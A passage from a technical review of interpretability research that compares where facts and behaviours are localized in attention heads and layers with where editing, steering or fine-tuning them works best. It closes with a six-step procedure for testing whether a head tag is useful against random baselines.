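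The single-head edits restrict only b to the chosen head. The outputs of all 32 heads in the layer can still determine, through the vector a, when the edit applies. The experiment therefore shows that one arbitrary head can be enough to write the change into the residual stream, but not that this head's own output contains enough information to control the edit.

### Editing facts away from where they are stored

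*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found a similar mismatch in the feed-forward layers of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using 652 facts that the model answered correctly.

They located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For example, the model assigns probability 0.923 to "Seattle" as the completion of "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. They then restore the original outputs of a few neighbouring layers and measure the tracing effect, which is the fraction of the lost probability that returns. If the probability rises to 0.5, the effect is (0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or 0.54.

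The study changed facts with ROME, which alters one weight matrix in one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. It scored each edit by how much the probability of that answer rose, as a share of the largest possible increase. If a fact were best edited where the model stores it, this score should be higher in layers with a large tracing effect.

The study found no relationship between a layer's tracing effect and the success of editing that layer. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit-success scores, and the tracing effect alone for 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the explained share only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was slightly negative (−0.13).

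ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. Huang's copying task had the same problem, with accuracy already close to its maximum. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one layer or five, and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing never accounted for more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

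They suggest that many layers could supply a given fact, and that a strong edit in one layer can override the output of the others. Causal tracing would then correctly identify where the intact model carries a fact, but would not predict where a new fact can be inserted.

### Evidence that the choice of heads matters

Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, report that choosing the right heads does improve a trained edit. Their method, also called LoFiT, keeps all of the model's original weights frozen and has two stages:

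1. Learn a set of scaling factors A for every head, which change its result z to (1 + A) ⊙ z, where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors number by number. A penalty keeps most of the factors small. Tag the 3% or so of heads with the largest factors.
2. Discard the scaling factors and learn one vector v for each tagged head, which changes its result to z + v.

This tag measures how much training on the task changes each head. Attention and ablation scores don't measure this, and it is closer to what someone planning to train the heads needs to know.

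Yin and colleagues repeated the second stage with random heads and with heads chosen by probes. They tested Gemma-7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B on TruthfulQA and two reasoning tasks, MQuAKE and CLUTRR. In MQuAKE the model must reason from a made-up fact in the prompt, and in CLUTRR it must work out family relationships. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three models.

| Heads trained | TruthfulQA | MQuAKE | CLUTRR | Average |
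|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7 | 22.5 | 63.2 | 38.5 |
| Random | 52.0 | 68.1 | 88.2 | 69.4 |
| Chosen by probes | 56.8 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Chosen by LoFiT | 58.4 | 73.0 | 88.7 | 73.4 |

The heads LoFiT selected did best on average, but training random heads produced 89% as much improvement. The share was 78% on TruthfulQA, 90% on MQuAKE and 98% on CLUTRR, where random heads did better than those chosen by probes. The advantage of LoFiT's heads over random ones also varied between models. On TruthfulQA, it was 11.5 points in Llama 2 7B but only 2.4 points in Llama 2 13B.

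In another test, they trained the heads chosen for one task on a different task. On TruthfulQA and MQuAKE, this gave lower accuracy than training the task's own heads in all three models, by as much as 10 points on TruthfulQA. In Llama 2 13B, heads chosen for another task sometimes did worse on TruthfulQA than random heads. This is good evidence that the selection reflects the task and doesn't just find heads that are easy to train. CLUTRR was again the exception, since it didn't need its own heads.

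### Edit strength, task and measure

The LoFiT results and Wang and Veitch's both come from trained edits and include TruthfulQA, but they differ in several ways.

| | Wang and Veitch | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the edit learns | A vector for each chosen head, and a strength that depends on every head in the layer | A fixed vector for each chosen head |
| TruthfulQA training data | 6,560 pairs of answers | Answers to 326 questions |
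| Tasks | Truthfulness | Truthfulness and two kinds of reasoning |
| Main measure | Ratings of written answers | Multiple-choice accuracy or exact answers |
| Random heads | Often as good as tagged heads | 4 points worse on average |

Wang and Veitch's experiments show that the tagged heads' advantage depends on the strength of the edit. With the same heads and the same measure, the advantage was large when the edit was a simple steering vector and mostly disappeared when the edit was trained. Their trained edit is also more flexible than LoFiT's, which makes it more likely to make up for a poor location. In a model of this size, it has 4,224 learned parameters for a single head, while LoFiT has 4,096 for all 32 of its chosen heads together.

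The choice of measure also explains some of the disagreement. Multiple-choice accuracy compares the probabilities the model gives to prewritten answers, including answers it might never produce itself. On this measure, Wang and Veitch also found that the probe-selected heads kept a slight advantage over random ones after training, so the two studies are closer on TruthfulQA than their conclusions suggest. Yin and colleagues tested LoFiT on answers the model wrote, but in that test they compared it with other training methods, not with random heads.

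Other work supports the idea that simple steering depends more on the choice of heads. In *LocUS*, Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) select heads by what the heads write. To reduce toxic language, for example, they choose heads whose outputs point largely along the unembedding vectors of toxic words. Adding an untrained steering vector at 42 such heads in Mistral-7B lowered the share of toxic answers from 23.7% to 0.3%, compared with 6.0% when steering every layer and 10.2% when steering the same number of heads chosen by probes. The researchers suggest that probes can detect toxicity at many heads, but only a few write it strongly. However, their main comparisons don't include random heads, and steering the selected heads also made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text.

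A poor choice of components is harder to correct when an edit removes them than when it trains them. In *CircuitKIT*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of edit in Llama-3.2-3B, using yes-or-no questions and scores that covered both attention heads and feed-forward blocks. When they removed 30% of these components, the best circuit-finding method preserved 98.6% of the model's accuracy, the worst preserved 50.2%, and random selection preserved 51.9%. When they instead trained 30% of the parameters and froze the rest, selected parameters did 0.1 percentage points worse than random ones on average across 16 combinations of model and selection method.

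This may be partly because the important components change during training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked these changes in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and found them larger in attention than in feed-forward layers. In Mistral-7B, they fine-tuned either 800 components selected from the original model or 800 random ones. Both did better than fine-tuning the whole model, but the selected components did not do substantially better than the random ones.

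Selecting which components to train helped slightly more when the goal was to make a model forget biology. The model got 73.6% of the questions wrong after the selected components were trained and 71.6% after random ones were. When the goal was to forget an induction task, which depends mainly on attention, the figures were 95.5% and 95.2%.

In one of these experiments, it still mattered which components were trained. The researchers trained the whole model on arithmetic and identified which components were important after training. They then went back to the original model and trained only those components, which worked clearly better than the earlier selection. This isn't practical, because it requires training the model once to find out what to train. But the result suggests that a useful tag for training would have to predict which heads will matter later, and the scores for induction,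 retrieval and refusal measure only what heads do now.

### A procedure for checking a tag

These results suggest six checks to make before relying on a tag:

1. Make the intervention at the input to the output projection, and confirm that the numbers belonging to other heads don't change. If the aim is to remove the head, use the kind of ablation that matches the planned removal.
2. Measure a continuous quantity, such as the log-probability of the right answer or the gap between two logits, as well as the behaviour itself. Make sure that the intact model's accuracy isn't close to 0% or 100%.
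3. Choose the heads on one set of examples and test them on another, preferably with different wording.
4. Compare the tagged heads with many random sets of the same size from the same layers. If another tag could explain the effect, repeat the test without the heads that carry it, as in the ablations that excluded function-vector heads. Report what the random sets do, because they can have a sizeable effect themselves, as in the Soteria experiment.
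5. Test other tasks that the intact model can do and that shouldn't depend on the tagged heads.
6. If the plan is to steer or train the heads, make the same edit at random sets of heads, with the same data, number of trained parameters and effort spent on tuning. If the random heads do as well, the tag hasn't helped to choose the location, even if the ablations show that the model needs the tagged heads.
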